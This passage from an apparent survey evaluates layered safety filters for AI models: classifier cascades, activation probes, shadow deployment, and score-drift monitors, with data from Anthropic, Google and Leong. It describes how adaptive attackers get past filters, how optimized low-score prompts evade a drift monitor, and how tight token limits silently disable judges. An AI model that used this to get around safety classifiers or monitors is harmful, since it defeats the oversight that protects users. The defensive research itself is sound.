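Each column contains a fixed set of attacks, so the table gives no upper bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Yang warns that even a pair of layers nearly equivalent to two independent ones may offer little protection against someone who targets the inputs both layers miss.

Adding recorded attacks as another column helps only partly, because attackers designed them to get past the full stack. If B is removed, a real attacker can concentrate on A and C. Replaying the recorded attacks would miss any new ones this makes possible, and so could underestimate B's contribution.

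Measuring that contribution requires a new attack on each version of the filter, with the same budget and several repeated runs. The attacker also needs more than one method, because the guard model around Vicuna appeared more than six times as leaky under the second method as under the first. Even then, the result is only the success rate of the attacks tried, and a more skilled attacker might find others.

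## Evidence from filters built for production

Live traffic shows how a filter behaves with its real users, who bring their own mix of topics and formats, change their habits over time and rarely attack it. The refusal rate measured on this traffic is the one users will experience, whereas the rate on a benchmark may be different.

Live traffic has no labels. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 harmful cases, enough for a modest benchmark, would take about a million labels on randomly sampled exchanges. Labeling only the blocked exchanges takes much less work, but it can only measure how many blocks are correct, not how many attacks got through. Developers also can't freely remove a layer to measure its contribution, because real attacks could then succeed.

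### Trial runs and replays

In shadow deployment, a developer runs a new layer on live traffic without letting it block anything. The existing filter still controls what users see, while the developer logs the new layer's outputs to measure how much traffic it would have blocked or sent to a later layer.

In a shadow deployment, users never see the new layer's refusals, so they don't reword their requests and attackers don't adapt to it. Conversations that the layer would have ended also continue, and their later messages can raise more flags.

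Developers can also replay the same logged traffic through several versions of a filter. Replay works best for layers that check requests, because the logged answers came from whichever model was running at the time. To test a probe, the developer has to run the current model on the old text to get its activations.

Neither method can measure how many harmful requests a filter misses unless the requests are labeled. To measure misses, developers use known harmful requests in a test environment, where they can switch safeguards off without endangering anyone.

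### Four versions of Anthropic's filter

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's filter, which is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first uses separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. The second uses a single classifier that reads the request and answer together, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The third is a cascade in which a smaller classifier sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

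The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the filter combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe therefore affects both which exchanges reach the classifier and the final decision, so an ablation that removed it would measure the two effects together.

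| Version | Compute, relative to first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One combined classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

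A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The final version has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the first version, a result at least this favorable would still occur about 15% of the time. The tested versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the third version. Experts outside the reward program later found attacks on the third version that worked across the target questions, so the program's results didn't show everything a skilled attacker could do.

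The savings in compute are much clearer. The third version uses 5.4 times less compute than the second. An updated classifier alone accounts for a threefold reduction, and the routing accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two. Replacing the first classifier with a probe cuts compute about eightfold again. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the final system's added compute at about 1%.

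### The probe and the classifier on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the components on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, none of whom had supplied training data. The test holds out people, as a leave-one-dataset-out test holds out datasets. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best, clearly better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. This fits Yang's finding that layers add more to each other when they work in different ways, although rank correlation doesn't directly measure how often both layers miss the same attack.

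The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which favors the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well when combining the probe with the larger classifier. They also counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged the answer at any point, and acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

Another ablation tested two changes to the probe's training. The first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive word pieces, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. The second deals with a mismatch in the labels, which apply to a whole exchange even though the probe has to score it as the text appears. With ordinary training, a harmless opening that sometimes leads to a harmful answer would push the probe toward uncertainty. The new training weights the error at each position t by

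w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged raw score at t and the sum runs over all positions. Positions that the probe considers harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. The researchers trained probes with neither change, with each alone and with both, and both together gave the lowest attack success rate.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Matching thresholds on general conversation therefore didn't equalize false positive rates on science.

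### Refusals on live traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final version in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the filter flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

These two figures allow a substitution test. If the second stage always returned "harmful", the filter would block all 5.5% of traffic that reaches that stage, 110 times as much as it blocks now. If it always returned "harmless", the filter would block nothing, because the probe never blocks by itself. Unlike BARBICAN's arbitration layer, this stage receives mostly traffic that it should release, and it can release it.

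The 0.05% includes both correct and incorrect flags, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's original system in 2025, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%. The second and third versions refused less than the final one. Some of these differences may come from the traffic, since the models and periods were not the same.

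Here too, refusal rates changed on live traffic. The researchers set the first two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but those versions refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. During development and testing, the researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. Comparing stored scores would never expose such bugs, so the complete system needs testing too.

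### Google's probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect cyber misuse on several distribution shifts they expected in production. They trained most designs on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except 41 longer conversations. Some harmless test prompts came from logged traffic on a different Google product from the one that supplied training data. They made the long prompts by surrounding requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

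| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
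| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each word piece, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The rolling version takes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive pieces and keeps the highest, so distant text can't dilute a harmful sentence's score.

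Taking the highest value gives a longer prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. The linear probe that does this flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75.4% of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Another design, which adds up the highest values from 20 scoring functions, flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. Some of the prompts used to score them were long, so testing the selected design on long attacks wasn't a test on an entirely new kind of input. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The best designs trained on short prompts performed too similarly to name a winner. When the researchers resampled their training runs,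 the rolling probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time.

Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42.5% of the prompts from automated red teaming. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% and 20.7%, respectively.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This makes sense when attacks are rare, but it can hide a near-total failure on one type of attack. The linear probe that averages its scores misses almost every long attack, yet it has a lower weighted error than the one that takes the highest moving average.

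Pairing the rolling probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more prompts than the optimal number increased the error, which means the probe was right on some prompts where Flash was wrong. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second layer than Flash at every cost.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers varied the thresholds on the test data. They consider this acceptable since they changed only one parameter. They also give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Google has since put probes based on this work into production, but the error rates here all come from test datasets.

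### Safeguards on and off

Measuring the filter's effect requires runs with the classifiers on and off, using the same model, tasks, settings and number of attempts. A run with the classifiers off measures only the model. If the model completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks in that run, adding the filter might reduce that to 2% or leave it at 40%. A result of 2% with the filter on is also ambiguous by itself, because the model might have refused nearly everything without the filter.

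System cards, which developers publish to document their models' capabilities and safety, include results from tests run without safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests when it runs without safeguards. Such results help in judging how dangerous a model is, but they aren't evidence about its filter.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to a matched comparison. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5, whose classifiers detect cyber use and hand the request to Opus 4.8, scored about the same as Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are otherwise the same model, the classifiers removed most of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on these tests. These scores don't measure attack success rate, because the requests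 in capability tests aren't disguised to hide their purpose. The fallback model also has cyber skills of its own.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. The comparison removes the whole prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety instructions. A cleaner ablation would delete only those instructions.

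Neither production study publishes a fully matched figure. Cunningham and colleagues use an unprotected model to decide how detailed a harmful answer must be, but don't report how often the same attackers would have succeeded against it. Kramár and colleagues measure whether a detector flags a prompt, but Gemini might have refused some of the prompts the detectors missed.

### Watching for shifts after release

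Once a filter is in use, an operator without labels can still track its scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |share of recent scores ≤ x − share of reference scores ≤ x|

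If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. Leong set this threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift.

The main experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift in 800 runs. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the shift and a comparison stream without a shift triggered no alarm. With the 100-score window, those alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

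This is an easy test, because the traffic changes abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. The monitor can also react to changes unrelated to harm. One shift was supposed to place harmful text inside long documents, but the test software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters. As a result, the classifiers received only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts, yet the monitor still raised alarms. In another test, mixing harmless prompts from five sources increased the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

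Small changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected a change at least 80% of the time only once 20% of the traffic had shifted. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% shift after about 930 prompts, but Leong got conflicting results for its false alarms on mixed traffic. On a service where 0.05% of traffic is harmful, a tenfold increase would bring the harmful share to only 0.5%. I expect this kind of monitor would detect a change in ordinary use long before it detected a new attack campaign.

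A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores may miss a successful attack entirely. When attackers had optimized prompts to get low scores from the classifier, the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless traffic. Comparing two classifiers' scores worked better. Of 49 such prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, 37 triggered an alarm because Llama Guard's score was so different.

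### What the monitoring guarantees cover

Leong claims no permanent guarantee for the score monitor. Its false alarm rate applies only to streams similar in length and content to those used to set the threshold. A second monitor in the study is based on betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ(T − μ₀)

where T is the new observation, μ₀ is the average expected without a shift, and λ is a bet chosen before seeing T. If the observations are bounded and their expected value stays at μ₀ whatever came before, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a wealth of 20 would then have at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor ran. But this requires knowing μ₀ exactly, and Leong estimated it from 500 scores. In simulations, this raised the false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5% over 500 prompts.

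Leong tries to keep the classifier reliable after an alarm by using conformal prediction. The classifier can then return "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and anything other than a single label counts as undecided. The method uses labeled examples to set a threshold so that the answer includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the new inputs and the labeled examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, and a shift breaks this condition. The usual remedy is to give more weight to labeled examples that resemble the new traffic, but this restores the guarantee only if the weights are correct. Leong uses estimated weights and a simplified calculation, and so claims only measured results.

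On reworded harmful prompts, the share of answers that included the correct label fell from 91% to 39.5% for one classifier, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, all the labeled examples received the same minimum weight, and reweighting gained at most ten points on any shift. Compressing the internal representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5% on the one shift where Leong measured the recovery.

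The labeled examples in these tests were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the wording and the labels changed together. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers returned both labels. A classifier that always returned both would include the correct label every time without distinguishing harmful examples from harmless ones.

A filter can fail after release even if its traffic stays the same. Leong limited three reasoning models, acting as judges, to 16 tokens of output, as an operator might do to save money. None returned a usable score on any of 100 prompts, because hidden reasoning used up all 16 tokens. With 500 tokens, each returned a usable score on at least 99 of the prompts. If a filter treats an empty reply as "safe", a limit this tight would disable the judge without any error message. An operator can detect this by counting empty replies, which requires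 no labeled data.
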